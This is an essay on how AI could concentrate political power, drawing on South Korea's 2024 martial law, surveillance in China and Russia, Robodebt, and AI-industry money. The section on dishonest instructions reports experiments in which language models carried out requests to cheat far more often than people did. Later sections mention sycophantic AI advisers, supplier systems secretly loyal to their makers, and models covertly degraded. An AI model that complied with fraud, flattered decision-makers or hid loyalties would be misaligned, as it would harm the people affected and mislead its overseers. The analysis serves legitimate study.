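Between becoming a democracy in 1987 and President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law, South Korea had changed governments peacefully four times, and no other president had imposed martial law. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* classifies Yoon's actions as an attempted self-coup, in which a leader already in office uses illegal means to paralyse the other institutions of the state.

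Yoon declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. His decree banned political activity, including the Assembly's. But under the constitution a majority of the Assembly's 300 members could demand an end to martial law, so the outcome depended largely on who could get into the building.

The Constitutional Court later reviewed Yoon's orders one by one, in a ruling available in English as Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). Soldiers arrived at the National Assembly by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Yoon told the army's special forces to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside". He called the head of the national police six times, and the police closed off the Assembly. The defence minister had a military intelligence commander look for 14 people,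 including the Speaker, for possible arrest. Other troops went to the National Election Commission and took the phones of the staff on duty.

Citizens gathered outside to protest. Some legislators climbed over the walls, some forced their way past soldiers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and others never got in. By about one in the morning 190 were inside, and they voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. If the police had kept out 40 more legislators, the vote would have fallen one short of the required majority.

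The soldiers and police did much of what Yoon ordered. They surrounded the Assembly and some broke in, but they did not drag the members out. The court concluded that the Assembly could act so quickly only because the public resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. "Passively" may cover deliberate refusal, reluctance or confusion, any of which would have been enough.

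A formal check failed the same evening. The law requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law. Yoon briefly explained his purpose to the prime minister and nine other members but gave them no chance to state their views. They did not countersign the declaration, and he issued it anyway.

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025. Removal required six votes from a court with only eight sitting justices (Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*), and all eight voted for it. In February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. It found that he had meant to take over the legislature and govern without checks for a considerable time (Mediafax, *Un procuror cere pedeapsa cu moartea pentru fostul președinte sud-coreean*). The appeals court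 set its verdict for 26 January 2027, and prosecutors again asked for the death penalty (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026).

Yoon has lost other cases too. In July 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). In December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years, reduced from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) adds that his former defence minister also got 23 years, and a former head of military counterintelligence got ten.

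### The same night with obedient machines

If Yoon had given the same orders to machines that did whatever the president told them, they would have closed every gap in the cordon, including the walls, and removed the members when he ordered it. On the actual night, an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle in front of the cameras, and the soldier did not shoot. A crowd can embarrass or frighten a conscript who has relatives in the same city, but not a machine. With machines, the Assembly would not have reached the 151 votes needed to lift martial law, which would still have been in force in the morning.

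Yoon might still have failed. Judges could have ruled against him, though somebody would have had to enforce their rulings, and millions of people could have stopped work. But the crisis would have been much less likely to end quickly and with almost no bloodshed, and his opponents would have had to organise under a decree that banned them from doing so.

The machines in this scenario obey every order, but developers might instead build machines that refuse unlawful ones. Those machines would have had minutes to decide a question that took the Constitutional Court 111 days. The soldiers were in an easier position because they could act slowly without deciding whether their orders were lawful.

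The threat of punishment also deters people but not AI systems. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that public administration depends on staff who respond to penalties because they care about their careers and their freedom. An officer outside the Assembly could worry that martial law might end by morning and that a court might then ask what he had done. The person instructing an AI system might have the same worry, but a leader who has already declared martial law has accepted that risk.

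One failed self-coup can't show how often such reluctance saves a government, but research on more cases suggests that it matters. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares campaigns against governments and occupiers from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, and campaigns were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Some of this link probably runs the other way, since soldiers have good reason to desert a government that is already losing. Even so, a government whose forces could not desert would avoid one of the most common causes of a government's fall.

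### Experiments with dishonest instructions

Nobody can ethically test whether people and machines would storm a parliament, but small acts of dishonesty are easier to study. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the basic task, a participant privately sees the results of ten die rolls, reports a number for each, and earns that many cents. Someone who always reports a six earns 60 cents.

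The first two studies, with about 1,400 participants, examined the people giving instructions. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to tell a program which number to report for each roll, and about half were when they chose the example data that would train the program. Only about 15 per cent were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". So people cheated most when they didn't have to state explicitly how to cheat. A director who would hesitate to write "refuse everyone in that district" might find it easier to ask an AI system for lower spending there.

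The third study compared how people and GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, carry out instructions. The researchers had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, then gave them to GPT-4 and to 975 other people, who earned a bonus for complying. Both GPT-4 and the people followed nearly all the honest instructions. When the instructions asked for cheating on every roll, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time and people 42 per cent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The result held when the researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions meant for people and gave people those meant for GPT-4, so bolder instructions for the machine do not explain the difference.

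In the fourth study, the task was to report earnings, and a 35 per cent tax on them went to the Red Cross. GPT-4 complied with 61 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, and people complied with 26 per cent. Both cheated less than in the die game, perhaps because a charity would lose money, though the two games also differ in other ways.

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a warning would help. Without one, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of requests for full cheating in the die game, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. A general reminder about fairness and integrity made GPT-4 mostly honest but left the other three mostly dishonest. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best with all four. A dishonest user is unlikely to add such a ban, so it helps only if somebody else controls the software that inserts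 it.

The experiments are good evidence that these models, without special safeguards, did things that many people would not. They are weaker evidence about governments, because the participants risked a few cents by refusing, whereas a soldier may risk prison and an official her job. People would probably comply more often in real institutions. All four models were out of date by late 2026, and developers can train newer ones to behave differently.

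The percentages may also understate the difference between people and machines. As with the clerks in the housing office, each extra person needed to carry out an order adds another chance of refusal. Ten copies of one model don't add ten separate chances, because copies with the same training and instructions tend to respond alike. A leader can also test an order on a model in private and reword it until the model accepts, whereas a colonel will remember the first version and may repeat it to a journalist.

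### When people obey

People may seem a poor safeguard, because they have carried out massacres and deportations on their governments' orders. Bureaucracies train their staff to comply. Schmitz and Bryson quote Weber's description of the ideal civil servant, who carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". In South Korea, much of the leadership went along with Yoon. His prime minister has since been sentenced to 15 years in prison and his defence minister to 30 for their part in the attempt, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026). In the die game, two in five people cheated for a stranger when asked.

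Human refusal is unreliable, but it can work even when it is rare. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that a public service benefits from the variety of its officials' moral views. Some are strict, some are lenient, and one will question an instruction or report it. Replacing many officials with one AI system removes this variety, even if the system is more honest than the average official.

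A refusal can also matter when someone else then carries out the order. In 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. His attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than do it, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor the same evening. The country learned from the departures what Nixon had done, and he resigned the following year. If he had sent the order to an obedient program, the prosecutor could still have told the public about it, but no attorney general would have confirmed how bad it was.

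The objection is stronger where it concerns officials who refuse for bad reasons. The freedom that lets a clerk refuse to persecute a minority also lets a clerk refuse to help it, and officials who dislike an elected government's lawful policies may stall them. AI that reliably followed the law would do better than people in these cases. But it would have to follow the law even when its controller did not want it to, which is much harder to arrange than obedience to the controller.

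### Technicians and vendors

A ruler who replaces his officials with AI still needs the engineers who maintain it and the companies that supply it, and they could threaten to switch it off. Schmitz and Bryson warn that an AI system on which a government depends becomes "a potential tool of blackmail or ransom", and add that the supplier might go bankrupt or lose interest. In selectorate theory, anyone who can block the ruler belongs to the winning coalition, so automation would change who is in the coalition as well as its size.

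The size of the coalition still determines what the ruler must offer its members. The automated ruler in the earlier example had a coalition of 20. If 30 engineers join it, each of the 50 members can receive 2 in private rewards, four times what public goods would be worth to them. Another 150 people with the power to block him would have to join before public goods such as clinics were worth as much to each member as private rewards. A few engineers might refuse on principle, but a ruler can choose and watch 30 people much more carefully than 380.

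An AI supplier might not have more bargaining power than the government. Schneier and Sanders describe AI companies as vulnerable to coercion by political leaders and eager for their favour. A government can cancel contracts, open investigations or change the law, and a company with billions invested in one country can't easily leave. The two sides might also want the same things, in which case their bargaining would do little for anyone else.

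### Rulers who depend on their briefings

Officials also tell a ruler what is going on. If AI systems read the reports and write his briefings, he may keep the right to decide but lose most of his control over what he decides. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this with imperial China, where emperors could not read every report from a vast territory and relied on ministers and courtiers to do it.

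The best-known story concerns Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second Qin emperor. He presented a deer at court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials what it was. Some kept quiet, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, and then all the officials were terrified of him. The emperor could still give orders, but he had nobody left to correct what the chancellor told him.

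In Niu's second example, palace eunuchs gained power without having to lie. Emperors of the Tang dynasty used them as messengers to send military orders faster than the civil service could. In time the eunuchs began to decide which reports reached the emperor first. According to an official history, their power came to exceed the chancellor's.

AI systems that search, rank and summarise files and draft decisions occupy a similar position. A busy minister can approve a polished draft in a minute, but checking the documents behind it might take a week. Niu adds that language models tend to agree with what the user already believes. Zhao Gao needed threats to make the court call a deer a horse, but an agreeable AI adviser might call it a horse just because the emperor already had.

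If this is right, dictators may find AI less useful than they hope, and some might hesitate to rely on it. But that would do little to help the people they govern, because the power a ruler loses goes to whoever controls his briefings, perhaps a courtier or a supplier whose AI system is secretly loyal to it, and the public cannot remove that person either. A badly informed ruler may fall sooner, but he may also do more damage first, like the well-meaning director who trusts faulty tax data.

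The evidence that modern governments are in this trap is thin. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. The comparison can't show whether these governments deal with failures internally, before outsiders can object, or simply make fewer mistakes. Niu offers it only as a check on whether the idea is plausible.

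## What digital administration lets a government see and refuse

Digital records let a ruler learn a good deal about each person he governs, at lower cost and with far fewer officials in between, though he may still depend on officials for news of his own government. They also help him act on what he learns, by making it easier to refuse one person many services at once. AI has helped somewhat with learning about people but, so far, rather little with refusing them services.

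### Joining records

Legibility is how much a government can learn about each person from its records and sensors. The idea comes from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which describes how states gathered information centrally to administer people. States wanted this information for taxes and conscription, and some political scientists argue that states without it had to seek people's consent instead.

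Joining records can reveal things that none of them contains separately. Suppose a ministry in a city of two million wants to know which of its 3,000 employees gave a document to a journalist. The transport operator has a list of 20,000 people who used the station near the journalist's office that afternoon, and the phone company has a list of 400 people whose phones were near a particular café. If both lists use the same identity number as the ministry's staff list, a computer can find the names on all three in seconds. Chance alone would put only 3,000 × 1% × 0.02%, or 0.006 people, on all three, so anyone who appears there is a strong suspect, unless the ministry is next door to the café.

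This search needs a common identifier and permission to combine the lists, but not AI. AI matters more for letters, photographs and voice messages, which a government once could not use until a person had read, viewed or listened to them.

### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Imagine a government that collects 7,500 words a day from each of ten million people, counting the messages they receive as well as those they write. AI companies charge by the token (a word or part of a word), and 7,500 English words come to about 10,000 tokens, so the government would need to process about 100 billion tokens a day.

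In 2025 some small language models cost about 10 US cents per million input tokens. At that price the reading would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, about 37 cents per person. A better model at $1 per million tokens would cost $36.5 million a year. Having the model also write a one-line note on each person would add a few per cent to the cost.

Someone reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour for each person's messages and could cover 16 people in an eight-hour day without breaks, so the government would need 625,000 readers every day. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of roughly 16 million. If all of them had done nothing but read at this speed, they would have kept up with about 1.5 million people, or 9 per cent of the population.

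In some ways, the comparison makes the software look more capable than it is. The Stasi also had well over 100,000 informants, who could report what people said at home and at work. And the calculation assumes that the government already has the messages, but it cannot read encrypted ones unless it gets into people's phones or makes messaging companies help.

The AI also makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the ten million people are organising protests, and the AI finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. It produces 900 correct names and about 100,000 wrong ones. Checking all of them at half an hour each would take around 6,300 people a full day. That is 99 per cent fewer people than the government would need to read everything, but it is still a large staff, who could leak information or refuse to do the work. A government willing to punish innocent people could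 skip the checks and would not need this staff.

### Databases and arrests in China

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictatorship that knows more about people is more likely to treat them worse than better, although the same knowledge could show it which villages need a clinic. A dictator who cannot tell determined opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied will spend money on everybody, because better services keep the dissatisfied from joining a protest. Once he can identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper. For example, police who know which 50 people in a town of 10,000 would lead a protest can detain them for less than the price of a clinic.

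Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that different places completed at different times. Its first phase joined population databases and put identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on a police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures (regions made up of several counties) had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 had not. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, using data on about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. Spending on public security grew 11.6 per cent more where the system was complete. Using a second method, which allowed for each county's spending in the previous year, Xu found a difference of 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as the upper and lower bounds.

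The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. To study its effect, Xu used records of about 4,500 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Pilot counties detained about 0.1 more people a year than the others, a large increase given that the average county detained only 0.13. The gap had closed by 2017. The data cannot show whether the police had already arrested most of the dissidents by then or the dissidents had learned to hide.

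Welfare spending kept rising in the counties with surveillance, but more slowly than elsewhere. The shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the extra spending on security, so security spending alone does not explain it. This fits Xu's theory that arrests were replacing benefits.

The evidence on spending is weakened by the way Xu identified the 40 prefectures, which was from a ministry award for excellent work on the project. Police forces keen enough to win it might have spent more anyway. Spending in the two groups had moved together before 2005, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The study also provides little evidence about AI, because the first phase consisted of databases, scanners and keyword searches, and facial recognition came to the camera network only later.

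### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts awarded to facial-recognition companies. There were 9,267 episodes, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

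It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest. Police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might suggest that AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which the police cannot control and which makes protests more or less likely through certain combinations of rain, thunder and other conditions. In prefectures where the police had one standard deviation more AI, weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought.

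These results are the best evidence that AI itself adds to a government's control, because cameras without it had no measurable effect. The size of AI's effect is uncertain. In the simplest version of the analysis, the margin of error around the estimate of a quarter runs from almost zero to about a half. The researchers also counted police contracts by supplier, and companies that make facial-recognition software sell other products too, so some of the contracts may not have been for facial recognition.

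A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. A government with fewer officers on patrol has fewer people who might hesitate when ordered to disperse a crowd.

China still uses a great many people for surveillance. The political scientist Minxin Pei, interviewed in *Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), thinks the Communist Party's control owes less to facial recognition than to its labour-intensive organisation of domestic spying. Even the police system in Xinjiang, where the government has detained Uyghurs on a mass scale, uses AI for only part of its work. The system combines data on faces, medical records, electricity use, locations and even second-hand car sales. But simple rules, rather than AI predictions, determine whom it picks out for detention, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi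 and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six AI systems in six countries.

### Red codes in Henan

When records are kept on paper, excluding a woman from her bank, the railway and her clinic requires three organisations to act, and staff at any of them may ignore the request. If all three check the same digital identity, someone can exclude her from all of them by changing one entry. The clerk who turns her away may not know why and may be unable to override the refusal.

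Venezuela is an intermediate case, in which software identified the government's opponents but could not punish them by itself. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed the names to public offices in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. After the release, the earnings of people identified as his opponents fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points, according to a study that Xu cites. Officials and employers still had to look people up and decide to act, and many presumably did not bother.

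During the Covid-19 pandemic, people in China had to show a coloured health code on their phones to enter public places or use transport. A red code barred them from both and meant quarantine. In 2022 four rural banks in Henan province froze deposits, and customers from all over the country travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to get their money or protest. Many found that their codes had turned red even though they had followed the health rules.

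Two city officials decided to turn bank customers' health codes red to stop them from protesting, and two other officials and a deputy manager of the city's data company carried out the decision. They changed the codes of 1,317 customers, according to the investigation reported in China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Of these customers, 446 had already arrived in Zhengzhou, and the other 871 were outside the province and never reached the city (Zhang, *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*). Without using AI, five people with access to an ordinary database did what would once have required a police operation at every station.

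The customers complained online and to journalists, and the case was hard to deny because the people with red codes had only their bank in common. The authorities announced an investigation within days. They dismissed the most senior of the five, demoted his deputy and gave the other three lesser punishments. They acted faster than most courts would have, but this was the Communist Party disciplining its own officials, and it named nobody above them. Three weeks later more depositors reported red codes, and many said their codes turned green as soon as they rang a city hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022).

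### Russia's draft register

Unlike the health system that the Henan officials misused, Russia's draft register was built to exclude people, and the government wrote the penalties into law. Officials once had to hand a man his draft summons in person, which made it easy to avoid. A 2023 law made electronic summonses equally valid, and the register expanded from three test regions to the whole country in 2025, as The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025) reports. The register combines each man's address, employment, education, tax, pension, health and court records.

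Russian law treats a conscription summons as delivered seven days after it enters the register. The man summoned may not leave Russia from the day the summons enters the register. If he fails to appear within 20 days of the date on the summons, he may not register a business, take out a loan, register property or drive. *Delivery of conscription summonses*, a guide from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes these rules.

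The register worked unevenly at first. By the end of October 2025 one lawyer had recorded electronic summonses in about 20 regions, and he said only the travel ban was in force. Some men still flew out because border officers could not see their summonses. IStories (2025), a Russian investigative outlet, published an account from a man who was stopped at a Moscow airport. He said officers told him the ban was in their database and they could do nothing about it. A group that helps conscientious objectors doubted whether his documents were genuine.

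More of the penalties have since come into use. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Automatically Bans Men From Leaving Country After Missing Military Enlistment Summons* reports that a conscript in Kaliningrad ignored a summons in November 2025, and about 20 days later the system automatically generated a decision with five restrictions on his business, property and driving. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet and this is a single case, but it matches what the law prescribes. The register does all of this with databases and fixed rules, without AI. It has removed the official who came to the door and could have taken a bribe or accepted a story that the man had moved away.

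Leaving the country gives less protection than it used to. In July 2026 the lower house of Russia's parliament passed bills to cut off exiled opponents of the war from online banking, property deals and consular services (The Moscow Times, *State Duma Passes 'Civic Death' Bills Cutting Off Exiled Critics From Banking*, 2026). The president signed the restrictions in August (SOVA Center, *Подписан закон об ограничениях уехавших в правах*, 2026). They apply to people abroad whom Russia is prosecuting for crimes or certain lesser offences. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which is not a neutral source, said that under the draft the restrictions would apply automatically once an agency put someone on the list, without a separate court order.

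### Moscow's metro and its online vote

Moscow's metro uses AI to recognise faces, so passengers can pay by looking at a camera. The city presented the system as a convenience. By 2022 the police had used it to identify and detain 141 people over protests, Sania and colleagues report. Some past protesters said officers arrested them shortly before public holidays, before any protest had begun. Without facial recognition, the police could not have picked these people out of millions of passengers. Legal protection was also weak, because Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and security services from its limits.

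Moscow's online voting shows what can happen when software, even without AI, takes over work that outsiders used to watch. In the parliamentary election of September 2021, about two million Muscovites voted online. Opposition candidates led in several of the city's 15 districts when only paper ballots had been counted. The online results came out many hours later, and candidates the authorities supported won all 15.

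Officials blamed the delay on a feature that let people change their votes. Online voters may also have been more supportive of the government, partly because public employers pressed their staff to register. So the reversal does not prove fraud. But party observers could not check the online count as they can a suspicious paper count, by asking to see the ballots. The opposition's lawsuits failed. By the 2024 city council election, electronic voting was the default in Moscow, and voters who wanted a paper ballot had to ask for one.

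### Federal records in the United States

American federal agencies have traditionally kept their records separate, partly because a 1974 privacy law restricts sharing. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove what he called information silos and share unclassified records with one another. The stated purpose was to find fraud and waste. Joining records does help with this, for example by letting a pension office check death certificates and stop paying people who have died.

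The first court rulings on this policy were mixed. A federal judge in Maryland barred staff of the Department of Government Efficiency from most personal records at the Social Security Administration, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court restored their access while the case continued. That November a judge in Washington found that the tax agency had probably broken the law by giving immigration officers the addresses of tens of thousands of taxpayers. A judge in California first stopped immigration officers from using data from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, but in December allowed them to use basic details such as addresses.

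These cases show that courts in a democracy can inspect such plans and sometimes stop them, which nobody could do for the depositors in Henan. But even if a judge orders an agency to stop sharing records, an officer who has already copied an address can use it the same day. AI was not essential to any of these disputes, because combining tables of names and addresses is ordinary database work. It would matter more afterwards, when people could use it to search the combined records in plain English instead of hiring analysts.

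Governments can also learn a lot from records they don't own. Flock Safety, an American company, has cameras that read car number plates in more than 6,000 cities. Its customers include shops and residents' associations as well as the police, and Sania and colleagues found that informal sharing among these customers lets federal agencies get around state laws on this data. Police officers have to enter a reason for each search, but many enter reasons too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was legitimate.

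### Access logs in Estonia

Estonia has linked its public records for more than twenty years and remains a democracy, so linking records does not by itself lead to dictatorship. Its agencies keep separate databases and request particular facts from one another through an exchange called X-Road, which began in 2001. If a family applies for a benefit, the welfare office can request the number of children from the population register without receiving a copy of the register.

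Each request for data leaves a signed record. Estonians can also watch their officials, by logging in to the state portal to see which agencies have looked at their data in many of the main registers. Officials who looked without a good reason have faced penalties. The logs are incomplete, since some databases don't report to the portal and the police can hide searches made in criminal investigations. They also reveal misuse only after it has happened, and they help only if the person who finds it can complain to somebody independent.

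Estonia's system would not by itself stop a government from refusing people access to services. Most Estonians use the same digital identity for banking, prescriptions and public services, so a government that controlled the identity system and ignored the courts could exclude a person from much of daily life. The system has worked under governments that voters could remove.

### Australia's automated debts

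Australia's experience was worse, although it had elections, courts and a free press. From 2015 the government tested and then expanded a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared welfare payments with tax records to find people who had been overpaid. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

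Australia's Robodebt system divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. For example, a woman might earn 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year and correctly claim unemployment benefit for the other half, when she earned nothing. Her yearly income would be 13 × 2,000, or 26,000 dollars, so the system would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she was out of work, and calculate that she owed money. Staff had previously checked such mismatches with employers, but under Robodebt she would have to find old payslips to prove that she did not owe the debt.

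Dividing by 26 did not require AI. The scheme reached hundreds of thousands of people because sending letters automatically cost almost nothing. From 2017 members of a review tribunal ruled in individual cases that the method was unlawful, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question and the letters kept going out. The government conceded a case in the Federal Court only in November 2019, and later agreed to repay or cancel about 1.8 billion dollars of debts. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

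These checks worked in the end, but only after about four years and a great deal of hardship. The main problem was that they were slow, as one would expect from Fisher's argument about slow institutions. Amsterdam did better with a program to detect welfare fraud, which did use machine learning. Tests before the pilot showed that the program wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others, and the city dropped it after a series of bias audits. It was the only one of the six systems compared by Sania and colleagues that the authorities had formally abandoned.

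### When people hide their views

Surveillance may make dictators less well informed, because people who know that the government is reading their messages stop writing what they think, or write the opposite. The economist Timur Kuran used such concealment to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Kuran argued that many East Europeans had pretended to support their governments, and stopped once they saw how many others had been pretending too. AI trained on years of insincere praise might overestimate a ruler's popularity until mass protests begin.

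Surveillance would mislead a ruler most if people noticed and resented it. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, ran an experiment that told college students in two regions of China about either digital surveillance or surveillance by people. Digital surveillance damaged their trust in one another less, which Xu attributes to the absence of a human intruder in their private lives. On this evidence, a government that watches through software may collect franker material than the Stasi did. But *Knowing Is Disturbing*, which combined a Chinese survey with 50 interviews, found that people who became aware of digital control thought worse of it. The survey included questions meant to detect respondents who were hiding their opinions.

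Rulers therefore have to choose between deterring people with surveillance that everyone knows about and collecting more honest data with surveillance that people don't notice. The deterrence may not last. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that monitoring makes Chinese citizens follow rules more closely at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk.

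This argument works best for opinions. People find it much harder to fake where their phones are at night, whom they call and what they buy, and a government can often act on those facts without knowing what anybody thinks. The officials in Zhengzhou only needed to know who had money in four banks. A ruler with good records might still misjudge how many people hate him and fail to foresee a revolt, but he could stop any particular person from boarding a train.

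## How AI wealth could become political power

The owners of AI companies may become rich enough to influence public officials. If AI replaces much of the workforce, its owners will receive a large part of the income that now goes to wages.

AI could lead to rule by the wealthy in two ways. First, the owners of AI companies could buy influence through donations, lobbying and the media, or gain it by controlling services that the government needs. Second, workers could lose leverage, because a government that no longer depends on their labour or taxes has less to fear from a strike. Either could happen without the other. A billionaire can buy influence even if everyone has a job, and workers whose labour isn't needed would have little to bargain with even if there were hundreds of small AI companies, none rich enough to sway a minister.

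### How money buys influence

Money buys the most influence when few voters are paying attention. Suppose a rule about electricity prices costs 100 million households $10 a year each and saves a handful of companies $1 billion. No household would hire a lobbyist over $10, but the companies could spend $50 million a year on lobbying and still keep most of the savings. The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance in 1965. It doesn't depend on AI, but AI companies might have much more to spend on lobbying. Some economists argue that checks and balances can even lead politicians to accept smaller bribes, by leaving them few other ways to profit from office.

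In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how AI companies might become that rich. He presents this as a worst case that governments should guard against, not as the likely outcome. In this scenario, a government fears falling behind China and needs economic growth to pay for pensions. It exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy, copyright and privacy, then helps to finance them and protects them from spies. With lighter regulation and cheaper capital than anyone else, the companies buy up power stations, chip makers and the firms that use their models.

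AI companies could also take the profits of firms they don't own. Imagine an accounting firm that spends $6 million a year on staff. It replaces most of them with AI for $1 million a year and keeps a few people for another $1 million, so it saves $4 million a year. The AI company could later raise its price to almost $5 million, and the firm would still spend less than if it rehired its staff. The AI company could probably charge even more, since finding and training accountants is expensive. This works only if no rival offers an equally good model for less.

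Carvalho expects such companies to have more than money to bargain with. When wages disappear, income tax revenue will disappear too, just as more people need benefits. The government would have to negotiate a tax on the AI companies instead, which would give the companies a say over what the money pays for. They could also cut off a critic or a whole country from their best models, or secretly supply worse ones. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain* gives his example of model quality falling by 1 per cent, compounded over a decade. If that means 1 per cent a year, the customer would end up with a model almost 10 per cent worse and no obvious way to prove it.

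Elon Musk has already made a decision of this kind about another technology. He said in 2023 that he had refused a request to switch on his company's satellite internet service near Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian ships.

The argument about concentrated wealth depends on a few companies staying well ahead of the rest. Carvalho accepts that this became less likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could run. But he thinks large profits might then go to whoever builds the most popular services on top of the models, much as Google and Facebook earned more from the internet than the companies that supplied its equipment.

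### Whose preferences American policy follows

Some evidence suggests that wealth already affects policy in the United States. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) used 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed policy changes and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that a fifth of affluent Americans supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four-fifths supported. The views of the average citizen made almost no difference once the views of affluent people and interest groups were taken into account.

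*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017), a critique based on the same data, found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got the result they wanted 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Such frequent agreement also makes it hard to determine statistically whose views mattered. The "affluent" in this research are people at the 90th percentile of income, who are more likely to be well-paid professionals than billionaires, so the research can't show how much influence the owner of an AI company would have.

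Gilens and Page think that average citizens mostly get what they want because richer people happen to want it too. While the two groups agree, it makes little practical difference whether Gilens and Page are right, but it would matter much more if AI gave the groups different interests. For example, surgeons, bus drivers and employers who need educated workers all want good public schools, but the owner of a fully automated company might not want to pay for those schools.

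### AI money in the 2026 elections

The American elections of November 2026 tested how far AI money could sway voters who were paying attention. Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates, took opposite sides. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. Its donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter safeguards and had backing from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Public First's non-profit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. But Anthropic stipulated that nobody could spend its money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

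According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First reported spending more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. An independent tracker counted only $79 million across 68 congressional races, perhaps because it left out state races and other costs. These are large sums for a single issue, but Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

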